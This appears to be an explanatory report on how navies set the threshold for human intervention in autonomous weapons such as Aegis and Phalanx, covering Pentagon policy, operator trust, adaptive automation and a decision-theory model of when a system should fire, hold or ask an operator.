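# When a Human Must Intervene in an Autonomous Naval Weapon, and How the Threshold Affects Commanders' Trust

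## What it means for a human to be in or on the loop

An autonomous naval weapon is one aboard a ship or boat that can select and attack a target without a person directing each shot. Warships have had automatic guns of this kind since about 1980 as a last defence against missiles, and US policy now allows similar weapons on vessels with no crew. Any navy that uses one has to decide which actions the weapon may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may take unless a person stops it. The decision affects commanders' trust as well as safety. Commanders may leave the weapon off when the ship needs it if they doubt it, or let it fire on an airliner if they trust it too readily.

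Suppose a warship's radar picks up a contact (anything a sensor detects) 20 kilometres away, flying low over the water and closing at 300 metres per second, so that it will reach the ship in a little over a minute. The ship's combat system, the software that connects its sensors to its weapons, tracks the contact, finds that its speed and height fit an anti-ship missile, and assigns a gun to it. The crew may have done nothing so far. What happens next depends on an arrangement that somebody chose earlier.

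With a **human in the loop**, the system displays its recommendation and holds fire until the operator approves (**consent**). With a **human on the loop**, the system fires by itself unless the operator stops it (**veto**). With the human **out of the loop**, the last human decision is to switch the system on, and nobody can stop it from firing after that.

If the operator does nothing, the system holds fire under consent but fires under veto. An operator may fail to respond for reasons unrelated to the contact, such as a confusing display or an alarm on another screen. Under consent, this can cause a *missed threat*, a hostile contact, such as a missile, that the ship does not engage in time. Under veto, it can cause a *wrong engagement*, an attack on a civilian, friendly or otherwise unintended target, such as a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Choosing between the two arrangements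 is therefore partly a choice about which error an inattentive or overloaded operator will make. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), calls them "management by consent" and "management by exception".

Neither being in the loop nor being on it guarantees that a human thinks about the target. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) concede in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a supervisor with so little time may be unable to prevent the first wrong shot and may only be able to prevent the next ones. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, rejects veto altogether, arguing that a short time to object leaves no room for doubt or deliberation. Even when a human must approve an attack, an operator who presses "approve" by reflex exercises little, if any, judgment,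 according to a US delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020).

### The Pentagon's three categories

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the policy that most English-language writing on the subject starts from. It has its own vocabulary, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches to the loop terms in roughly this way:

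| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Closest Pentagon category | Naval example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon holds fire | *Semi-autonomous*: engages only targets that an operator has selected | A homing torpedo that a submarine crew fires at a ship it has found |
| On the loop | The weapon fires | *Operator-supervised autonomous*: selects and engages targets, but an operator can step in and end the engagement | The Phalanx gun in automatic mode, with its crew watching |
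| Out of the loop | The weapon fires, and nobody can stop it | *Autonomous*, without supervision | The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which searched an area for ships |

The loop terms match official definitions only loosely. The directive classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, because it distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Schraagen concludes in *Bounded Autonomy* that giving an operator the power to override a weapon does not make it semi-autonomous. NATO's definition of autonomy is different. It covers systems that function "without outside intervention", which fits poorly with a supervisor who can intervene.

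A human can be in the loop without being able to control the weapon after launch, because the semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles. Such a missile qualifies if the operator chose the target and launched the missile so that its seeker should find only that target. The target can be a group, but it must be a specific one, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels rather than any frigate of a certain class.

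It is unclear how far that original choice extends. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that breaks up and takes cover before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves open whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks, and the same problem would arise with a flotilla that scatters. A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the 2023 definitions may change.

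The same weapon can have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on its owner's operating procedure. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which would put that person in the loop.

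Authors also use the same terms for different things. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), a survey experiment with American officers, applies "human on the loop" to semi-autonomous systems whose recommendations humans supervise. On a warship, a system that makes a recommendation and waits for an answer needs human consent to act, so the survey's results can't be applied directly to a gun that fires unless somebody objects.

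### One vessel can combine several arrangements

Calling a whole ship or boat autonomous makes little sense. Scharre and Horowitz regard the label as meaningless unless it refers to a specific task. Firlej and Taeihagh list at least four functions in a weapon system (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and note that each can have its own degree of autonomy.

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV), a ship or boat with no crew aboard that is controlled remotely or by its own software, could mix all the arrangements on a single patrol. It might steer around other ships on its own, label contacts as trawlers, tankers or warships while an operator ashore watches and corrects the labels, and fire only after that operator approves. The phrase "human in the loop" would then describe only the firing.

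The functions also depend on one another. An operator who approves a shot at a "warship" is relying on that label, so the approval adds little protection if nobody has checked the label. Scharre and Horowitz describe the same dependence in air combat. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies largely on what a computer derives from radar. They still count the pilot as in the loop, because the pilot decides which aircraft to attack. That classification seems right, but a pilot can be in the loop without being able to notice a mistake.

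### The intervention threshold

The **intervention threshold** is the set of conditions under which the system must stop and involve a human before, or while, using force. A single number, such as a confidence score below which the system must consult a human, is not enough to define it because the risk of waiting also matters. For example, the software might rate two contacts as 90% likely to be hostile. The first looks like a missile over open ocean, 20 seconds from impact. The second is a small boat among fishing boats, ten minutes away. Waiting for a human may leave the ship unable to defend itself against the first, but carries almost no risk with the second.

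A usable threshold therefore combines several conditions: the system's confidence, the time remaining, the type of target, the location of the encounter, and whether the radio link to a human works. For example, a navy might let a USV fire unless an operator vetoes it if a contact flies like a missile, will hit within 30 seconds, and is far from any civil air route. If the contact might have people aboard, the USV would need an operator's approval to fire.

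*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) proposes "if-then" rules as international law. The "if" part covers what the mission is, where the weapon will operate and how it works. The "then" part prescribes one of five levels of human control. At level 3, a program selects targets and a human must approve each attack; at level 4, a human can only override; at level 5, no human is involved after activation. The proposed default is stricter than any of these, with a human choosing the target. The paper would accept level 4 for weapons such as Phalanx that defend occupied sites and vehicles, but would require more human control for weapons that loiter, learn or swarm, because these are harder to predict. It would rule out level 5 entirely. A navy could reject the default or the ban on level 5 and still write its own threshold as an if-then rule.

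Current US policy already contains such a threshold. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended.

The radio link differs from the other conditions because it determines whether the system can reach a human at all. If the link is down, the system cannot refer a decision to the operator, so its designers must have given it another instruction in advance. Under the Department of Defense's original 2012 directive, since replaced, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

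### Commanders, operators and trust

"The human" in these phrases can mean the commander or the operator. The **commander** is the officer who authorises the system's use, sets its limits and is accountable for the result. The **operator** is the person at the console who watches the system and approves or stops its actions. The Department of Defense names "commanders and operators" separately when it calls for human judgment over the use of force.

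Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses Phalanx to illustrate the division between commander and operator. Someone at command level authorises the gun to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can handle. Both have exercised judgment before the gun fires, although neither has approved the individual shot. Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office rewrote the directive, notes that the words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in it. He would drop the loop vocabulary because it blurs the commander's role with the operator's and implies continuous supervision, which many ordinary weapons do not have. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, would also drop it, arguing that it suited simpler, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness. These objections are strong when "the loop" is applied to a whole operation, but the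 terms are still precise enough to describe whether a particular weapon may engage a particular target before its operator approves.

The two roles also call for different kinds of confidence. An operator judges one contact at a time, while a commander judges in advance how the system and its operator will behave over a watch or a patrol. Most of the evidence on trust comes from outside naval command, much of it from people in roles like the operator's, so applying it to commanders requires caution.

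**Trust** here means the expectation that the system will perform reliably when something is at stake. **Reliance** is whether a person lets the system act, checks it, overrides it or switches it off. The two often don't match. A commander may think highly of an automatic mode but leave it off because the rules of engagement (the orders on when and against whom the ship may use force) forbid it. Another may doubt the same mode but switch it on because six missiles are coming and there is no alternative. Lushenko's working definition combines the two by treating trust as the *decision* to use a technology based on the perception that it will perform as expected. This definition is convenient in a survey, but a survey can record only what officers report, not what they do on a ship under attack.

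More trust is not always better. **Calibrated trust** is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. If a gun's software identifies missiles well over open water and badly against the clutter of a coastline, a commander with calibrated trust will rely on it less as the ship nears land. (Lushenko mentions "calibrated trust" as other scholars' name for trust in his sense, which is looser.)

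**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Sharkey describes operators who accept computer-generated solutions as correct and stop looking for information that contradicts them. Under consent, the bias would lead operators to approve attacks too easily. Under veto, it would be harder to see, because an operator who lets an attack proceed takes no action, whether or not they have checked the target. Samotin (2026) contrasts automation bias with *algorithm aversion*, a premature distrust of the machine's output. Lushenko warns that sceptical users can intervene so often that they lose the system's benefit.

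### What is particular to the sea

A USV may operate far beyond the horizon from the officer responsible for it, on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Horowitz writes that US forces are preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Civilian merchant ships, fishing boats and airliners also use the same waters and airspace as warships, which is easy to forget when a radar screen looks empty.

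Navies have decades of experience with automatic fire. Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper date from the 1970s and, as Schraagen points out, work without artificial intelligence. Once the crew activates them, they search for, track and shoot at anything within the limits operators have set, such as speed and angle of approach. They will also destroy a friendly target within those limits. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that, by 2015, had or were developing defensive weapons for land or sea with human-supervised modes.

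Much of the reassurance in that record comes from having a crew aboard who can shut the gun down by hand if the software stops responding. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, notes that the 2023 directive removed the older condition that people be in the same place as the weapon. The US Navy may now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel to defend it, without the special senior approval the old rules required. Such a vessel has no one aboard to cut the power, and the operator can veto the weapon's actions only while the communications link works.

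## How warships divide firing authority between crew and machine

Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, lets a captain choose how much of an engagement the computer carries out alone, and the captain can choose differently for each type of contact. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as a total weapon system "from detection to kill". Aegis can carry out that whole sequence, but crews normally let it do much less on its own.

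Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest public account of how crews use Aegis. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had a team of sailors fire simulated missiles in every mode. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, adds detail on the rules that crews write and how far crews trust them.

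### The crew writes the rules

A **doctrine statement** is an if-then rule, entered by a ship's crew, that tells the combat system how to treat contacts of a given kind. According to Montgomery, the "if" part can refer to:

- the contact's category (air, surface or underwater)
- its range, bearing and altitude
- its course and speed, and how close to the ship it will pass
- its identity, if known
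- its response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that friendly military aircraft answer with a code.

The "then" part is an automatic action. Real statements are not public, but an invented one might read, "If an airborne contact gives no friendly IFF reply, is flying below 100 metres, and is closing on the ship at more than 250 metres per second, engage it automatically." The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* explains that crews also use doctrine statements to manage the radar.

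Months before a deployment, a board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the likely missions and threats, then recommends statements for the captain to approve. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf might carry different statements from one in the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the statements with the radar on and the weapons disabled to see whether any local traffic would trigger a statement. *Army of None* points out that this test covers only peacetime traffic.

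Crews group the statements into packages. Non-saturation packages are for when operators have time to evaluate each contact. Saturation packages are for attacks with more missiles than the operators can handle. Galluch described setting up the saturation packages so that one button activates them all.

Scharre contrasts Aegis with the US Army's Patriot air defence system in 2003, whose operators had a handful of modes with rules that engineers had written years earlier. An Aegis captain who activates a statement has at least approved its wording and seen it tested, and so has a better basis for judging how much to trust it.

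### One contact in four modes

The contact from the previous section is 20 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres per second. In every mode, the Aegis radar detects and tracks it automatically, and a computer called Command and Decision compares its height, speed and IFF response with the characteristics of known threats. Operators watch this on their consoles. The modes differ in who or what then produces a firing solution (the calculation of how to hit the target) and launches a missile.

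| Mode | Who works out the firing solution | What the crew must do to fire | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operators, step by step | Target the contact and press the fire button | The ship holds fire |
| Semi-Auto | The computer does part of the work | Make the final decision and fire | The ship holds fire |
| Auto SM | The computer does more of the work | Take a positive action before launch | The ship holds fire |
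| Auto-Special | The computer | Nothing, once the weapons are live | The ship fires |

Despite its name, then, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop.

At Dahlgren, a manual shot took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missile left within what Scharre calls a handful of heartbeats. A prepared team ran these demonstrations against one simulated contact at a time, so they probably show the system at its fastest. If a manual shot takes 50 seconds, the contact in the example will be 5 kilometres away when the ship fires. If the shot takes 24 seconds, the contact will be about 13 kilometres away, and if it takes 5 seconds, more than 18. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound would cover the whole 20 kilometres in about 20 seconds, before a 50-second manual shot could leave the ship.

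A captain can set different modes for different types of target on the same ship. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft, which may have people aboard, while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. The threshold for human intervention therefore depends on the type of target, its behaviour and the time available.

Galluch usually left all of this off. He told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no active weapons doctrine, provided that he had it tested and ready. In his view, manual control works well against one or two missiles, but not when a watch of ten or twelve people is also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, likewise treats the automatic mode as a way to cope with large raids, and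 thinks it important that Aegis can revert quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

### Who activates a statement, and how the crew stops it

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that authority, but only in writing, to the tactical action officer, who directs the fight during a watch. The decision-maker therefore tends to be experienced. Galluch had served for eighteen years before taking command of a destroyer, whereas the officer who made the decision in the first Patriot friendly-fire incident of 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

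The crew can also block firing in hardware. The Fire Inhibit Switch takes a key, and while it is set to red, no voltage can reach the launchers, whatever the software has calculated. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the switch at red until Galluch gave the order, turned it to green for the shot, and turned it back immediately after launch. Galluch then had the team repeat the shot and abort it by pressing a button, which made the simulated missile destroy itself in flight.

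The switch combines consent and veto. If the crew does nothing while it is red, Aegis holds fire, even with Auto-Special active, but once it is green, Aegis fires unless the crew intervenes. Turning the key is a cruder form of consent than approving each shot, because it releases the ship's weapons rather than approving a particular target. Turning it for one missile would presumably also allow Aegis to fire at any other contact that matched an active statement.

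Montgomery regards the switch as part of a deliberate human break before engagement, which in practice turns a system capable of supervised autonomy into one with a human in the loop. The combat systems operators Montgomery interviewed didn't trust Aegis enough to do without the break. They found it hard to understand how doctrine statements would interact, and they knew that radar can show false contacts or miss real ones, particularly near a coast. The radar's error rate is classified. Montgomery names one interviewee, a former air defence instructor, and doesn't say how many others there were, so the interviews are informed testimony rather than a survey.

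Montgomery argues that waiting for an operator's permission is becoming dangerous as anti-ship missiles get faster. The paper opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea that is set to wait for that permission and has less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact. The scenario is plausible, but it assumes that the captain had not activated doctrine despite sailing close to known missile launchers. Under Galluch's approach, the ship would have a tested doctrine package ready for such a passage, and the hard part would be recognising in time that it was needed.

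### Phalanx: one switch for the whole sequence

The Phalanx gun is much simpler. The Navy training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* describes it as "essentially a stand-alone weapons system" with a local control panel, a remote one, and two anti-air modes, automatic and manual. In automatic mode, it treats everything within the crew's set limits the same way, from search to firing. A captain who wants automatic fire against missiles but human consent before firing on aircraft can specify that in Aegis doctrine, but with Phalanx must hope that the limits separate the two.

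Greater flexibility lets a commander match the threshold to the threat, but it also makes the system's behaviour harder to predict. Montgomery's interviewees found it hard to predict the combined effect of several dozen doctrine statements. A crew can more easily learn what a gun with two modes will do.

Many ships carry both Aegis missiles and the Phalanx gun. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) lists Phalanx as a component of the Aegis Combat System in *Aegis Modernization Program*, so one destroyer could have its missiles set to require crew consent and its gun set to fire automatically. Open sources don't make clear whether the Fire Inhibit Switch would stop the gun. Scharre writes that none of the ship's weapons can fire without the key, while Montgomery mentions only the vertical missile launchers.

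### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe arrangements like these with a scale. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who devised it for remotely operated undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Its ten levels are, in paraphrase:

1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
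3. The computer also suggests an option, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
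9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell the human.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human.

Consent corresponds to level 5 and veto to level 6. Semi-Auto and Auto SM are therefore both around level 5, although one is noticeably faster than the other. Auto-Special looks like level 6, but only if the crew has "plenty of time" to veto. If the missile launches within a few seconds, the mode is closer to level 7, although the abort button partly compensates. Later versions of the list replaced "plenty of time" with a "restricted time to veto", which fits a warship better but doesn't specify how short that time can be before the veto becomes nominal.

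*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the single-scale approach by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree. In Aegis's manual mode, a human decides to fire, but the radar finds and tracks contacts automatically, so the human depends on the computer's picture. A single scale would place this mode near the bottom for automation and miss that dependence. In 1988, the captain of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* personally gave the order to fire after the crew had mistaken an airliner for a fighter.

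Even four scales describe how a human and a machine share a task but omit who wrote the machine's rules, which is the main difference between Aegis and the Patriot of 2003. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that people control such weapons through the weapon's parameters, the environment in which they use it, and their interaction with it during use. Levels of automation mostly describe the interaction. A doctrine statement is control through parameters, and it may constrain the weapon more than a supervisor with three seconds to object. Designers also disagree about what the levels should measure. *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper on adaptive automation, notes that some frameworks rank systems by who has the authority to decide and others by who does which task.

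A ship also has a team of operators. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, adapt the six levels used for self-driving cars to a warship. At level 2 the operator is in control, with substantial help from automation. At level 3 the automation is in control and the operator has to monitor it, which Frizell and Weir think people do badly. In their example, every operator on a team works at level 2 or below. To save crew, a designer then automates two of the jobs and has one person monitor both, which creates a level 3 relationship that perhaps nobody intended.

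Auto-Special with live weapons would be level 3 on this scale, which Frizell and Weir would avoid where possible. They accept monitoring for short, discrete tasks where the person stays engaged, such as letting a car park itself. A few minutes of Auto-Special during a raid, with an officer's hand on the key, is closer to that than to a long motorway drive. The argument relies on an analogy with driving rather than on tests with naval crews, but it gives a reason to keep automatic modes brief however good the software is.

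### Authority that shifts with workload

On an Aegis ship, a person has to notice that the crew is becoming overloaded and activate a different package. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch defence research institute, designed a combat management system that would do both itself. This is called **adaptive automation**, in which the machine takes over work when the human has too much and gives it back when things are quiet. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009) wrote in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* that the literature then contained no examples in operational settings.

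Their design divides authority by contact. For every contact on the display, the operator and the machine separately record what they think it is and whether it is dangerous. The machine always forms its own view, even when the human is doing the job. Four levels determine how it uses that view, as de Greef and Arciszewski (2009), in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, explain:

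- **ADVICE:** the operator can look up the machine's view with a key press.
- **CONSENT:** the machine also alerts the operator when the two views differ.
- **VETO:** the machine acts on its own view and tells the operator, who can intervene.
- **SYSTEM:** the machine takes over the task entirely.

The label CONSENT is confusing, because at that level the machine only points out disagreements and does not ask for approval to act. Each task has its own level for each contact, so the machine might identify a distant airliner by itself while the operator identifies a nearby patrol boat. When the workload rises, more contacts move to the machine.

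Deciding when to move tasks between crew and machine is harder, because an overloaded operator is unlikely to stop and ask for help, and heart rate and similar signals lag behind the workload. The designers therefore combined two estimates. One measures performance from the number of unresolved differences between the human and machine views and the time the operator takes to respond to them. The other predicts workload from the number of contacts and how many are unknown, suspect or hostile. A separate safeguard reacts to a single neglected contact. For example, it could step in if a hostile missile came within a set distance and the crew had not engaged it, even if the operator was not otherwise busy.

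De Greef and Arciszewski tested parts of this in two experiments. Eighteen university students did a simplified version of the job in three scenarios, with 9, 19 and 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload clearly higher in each successive scenario. That supports using contacts to predict workload. However, the number and difficulty of contacts changed together, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

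The second experiment is more relevant to commanders. Its participants were four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. After a day of training, each worked alone at a realistic console through scenarios of about 20 minutes, identifying contacts, defending and steering the ship, and directing a helicopter. Some scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, while others involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack. The officers performed clearly better with adaptive automation than without it, and their reported workload and trust did not differ between the two conditions.

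*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010), which appears to be the full report of the same trial, gives an overall "efficiency effect" of 60%, and 65% in the more complicated asymmetrical scenarios. It found no negative side effects.

In the runs without adaptive automation, the officers fell further behind in the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous contacts. More contacts waited for identification and responses were slower, but unexpectedly the officers did not report a higher workload. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept their effort at a comfortable level by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something outside it. One participant admitted that he should have given the maximum rating for much of the time, because he did not get all the work done. If this is typical, a captain shouldn't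 rely on a watch officer's own sense of being overloaded as the signal to change modes.

These results are encouraging for identification work but are weak evidence about firing. Eight people in short simulated runs are too small a sample to estimate how often a rare wrong engagement would occur. The performance measures covered contacts handled and reaction times, not the quality of decisions to shoot. With so few participants, the unchanged trust rating could also hide a real rise or fall in trust.

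### Does shifting authority confuse the crew?

When control passes between crew and machine, people may lose track of who is doing what. An operator might assume that the machine is still watching a contact it has just handed back, or might be surprised when the machine acts. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over suddenly when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The flight software also switched to a mode with fewer protections against stalling. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, killing all 228 people aboard. Frizell and Weir fear a similar failure on warships, where a handover could follow battle damage and reach an operator who has little recent practice and does not know what is happening.

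The Dutch scheme partly avoids this because it normally moves work in the safer direction. The machine takes over contacts when the operator is busy and returns them when the operator has time to look at them. The danger would come if the automation failed during an attack and returned every contact at once.

To prevent the machine from taking responsibility that nobody meant to give it, Arciszewski and colleagues propose *working agreements*. Before the mission, the users set a lower and an upper bound on the automation, and the machine can shift authority only between them. A captain could, for instance, let the machine identify airliners at any level of automation but never let it go beyond the ADVICE level for engagements.

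This answers the part of the objection about authority, because a captain who has set the bounds knows the most that the machine may do, as an Aegis captain does after approving a doctrine statement. It addresses confusion less completely, because an operator can know the bounds and still not know which contacts the machine holds at a given moment. Narrower bounds would reduce both the confusion and the help the machine provides. The lack of side effects found among eight freshly trained officers is a good sign, but a convincing test would interrupt crews just after control shifts and ask them who was responsible for each contact. Until somebody runs that test, the Aegis practice of having a named officer order each change of mode seems the safer choice for firing.

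### AI aboard surface ships in 2026

Recent proposals for AI aboard warships are often modest. Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, published in July 2026, recommends that a destroyer's executive officer (XO, the second-in-command) expect uses such as finding patterns of faults in maintenance records, summarising the ship's logs, and retrieving the right procedure during a fire or flood. It says the software should explain its recommendations and run on the ship's own hardware, because satellite links fail and transmitting can reveal the ship's position. Babick wants AI to assist trained sailors' judgment, not to replace it, so proposals of this kind leave the firing threshold unchanged. They could still affect trust, since a crew's experience with a maintenance tool may affect its view of the next system.

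MARIN (2026), a Dutch maritime research institute, described an experiment with the Royal Netherlands Navy on how to organise the teams that would control uncrewed missile carriers. The officer who would authorise firing from such a vessel may be on another ship. The experiment compared two concepts under operational pressure, using eye tracking, heart rate, skin conductance, communication patterns and debriefings.

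## Calculating when the machine should ask a human

A captain who activates Auto-Special for a certain kind of contact has judged that firing without asking is better than waiting for an answer. Decision theory offers a way to calculate when that is true. Doctrine statements are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any navy sets its thresholds this way, but the calculation still shows what a captain has to believe to prefer one threshold to another.

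### Firing or holding

Suppose first that there is no time to involve a human, so the system can only fire or hold. The choice depends on three numbers:

- *p*, the probability that the contact is hostile
- *W*, the cost of a wrong engagement
- *M*, the cost of a missed threat.

Firing does harm only if the contact is harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*. Its expected cost, meaning the average over many such contacts, is therefore (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding does harm only if the contact is hostile, so its expected cost is *pM*. Firing is better when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

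*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

In an invented example, *W* is 100 and *M* is 25. A missed threat is less harmful here because the missile may still miss, or the ship's last-ditch gun may stop it. The cut-off is 100/125, or 0.80. At *p* = 0.9, the expected loss is 10 from firing and 22.5 from holding, so the system should fire. At *p* = 0.7, the expected loss is 30 from firing and 17.5 from holding, so it should hold.

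The cut-off depends only on the ratio of *W* to *M*, which differs between contacts and between ships. If the contact could be an airliner, *W* might be 1,000, which raises the cut-off to 0.98. If the ship is a USV with nobody aboard, *M* might be only 5, which raises it to 0.95. On these numbers, an uncrewed vessel should need more certainty than a destroyer before firing in its own defence, because less would be lost if it were hit.

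*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) applies the same formula to civilian problems such as detecting fraud and disease, where missing a case is usually worse than a false alarm. With a miss weighted at 10 and a false alarm at 1, the software should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a real case is above 0.09.

### Adding a human

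Now suppose that the system can also ask an operator. Asking has a cost, *c*, which covers the operator's attention and the delay. The operator also makes mistakes. In the invented example, the operator misses 10% of real threats and wrongly approves 5% of harmless contacts, so the expected cost of asking is:

*c* + (0.10 × 25 × *p*) + (0.05 × 100 × (1 − *p*)) = *c* + 5 − 2.5*p*

Asking is better than holding when this is less than 25*p*, which means *p* is above (*c* + 5)/27.5. Asking is better than firing when this is less than 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below (95 − *c*)/97.5. Asking is the best of the three options when *p* is between those two cut-offs.

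| Cost of asking (*c*) | Ask when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.55 and 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.73 and 0.82 |
| 17 | The band has closed |

With *c* at 2, the system asks the operator only when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.95. It holds fire below that range and fires above it. A simpler rule, such as "ask whenever the probability is below 0.95", would make it ask about every trawler on the radar.

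The band closes at 17 because the operator's answer can't be worth more than that. Advice is most valuable at *p* = 0.80, where firing and holding each have an expected loss of 20. Asking reduces that loss to 3, which comes from the operator's own errors. In general, the limit is *WM*/(*W* + *M*) multiplied by one minus the sum of the operator's two error rates. If those rates add up to 100%, the operator isn't worth asking even when asking carries no penalty.

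Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a test of this kind for deciding whether a human or a machine should handle a task. It uses the misses and false alarms of both, how serious each error is, and how often the problem occurs. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the effort of changing who is in control. When a switch takes equal effort from the human and the machine, an override is worthwhile only if the human is at least 50% inclined to intervene. This threshold rises as the human's effort grows.

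All of this assumes the operator has information the machine lacks. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled an autonomous weapon whose operator always makes the final decision. They calculated how much uncertainty the machine's classification left about whether the weapon would fire, and treated that as the operator's share of responsibility. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other contacts, that share fell below 20%.

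That model favors the human operator by assuming that the operator and the machine have separate evidence, such as a camera image for one and a radar return for the other. An operator who looks at the same radar track as the software will probably repeat its mistakes, so the error rates of 10% and 5% would be too optimistic for the contacts that the software gets wrong. In a related warning, witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

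### Why asking costs more as time runs out

A ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The maximum detection distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. The missile arrives 92 seconds later if it travels at 300 metres per second, or 31 seconds later at 900 metres per second.

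The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system needs 10 seconds to form a track and classify it, and that the ship must launch its interceptor before the missile comes within 10 kilometres. That leaves the crew 49 seconds for a decision with the slower missile and 10 seconds with the faster one. A manual shot that takes 50 seconds would be one second late in the first case and 40 seconds late in the second.

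Officers who fought in the Red Sea describe similar margins. In a 2024 CBS broadcast, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do about a ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer *Mason* said his ship could detect such missiles one to two minutes out. Ballistic missiles come from high altitude, so the horizon calculation doesn't apply to them, but the time left for a decision is about as short. Another destroyer used its last-resort gun to shoot down a cruise missile a mile away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have been about five seconds from the ship.

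As the deadline approaches, an answer is more likely to come too late. A late answer does harm only if the contact is hostile, so strictly it belongs in the operator's miss rate rather than in a fixed penalty for asking. If time pressure raises the miss rate from 10% to 50% and *c* stays at 2, the band narrows from 0.25–0.95 to 0.40–0.87. A large raid has a similar effect because each question delays the answers to the others. Frequent questions may also change how carefully operators answer.

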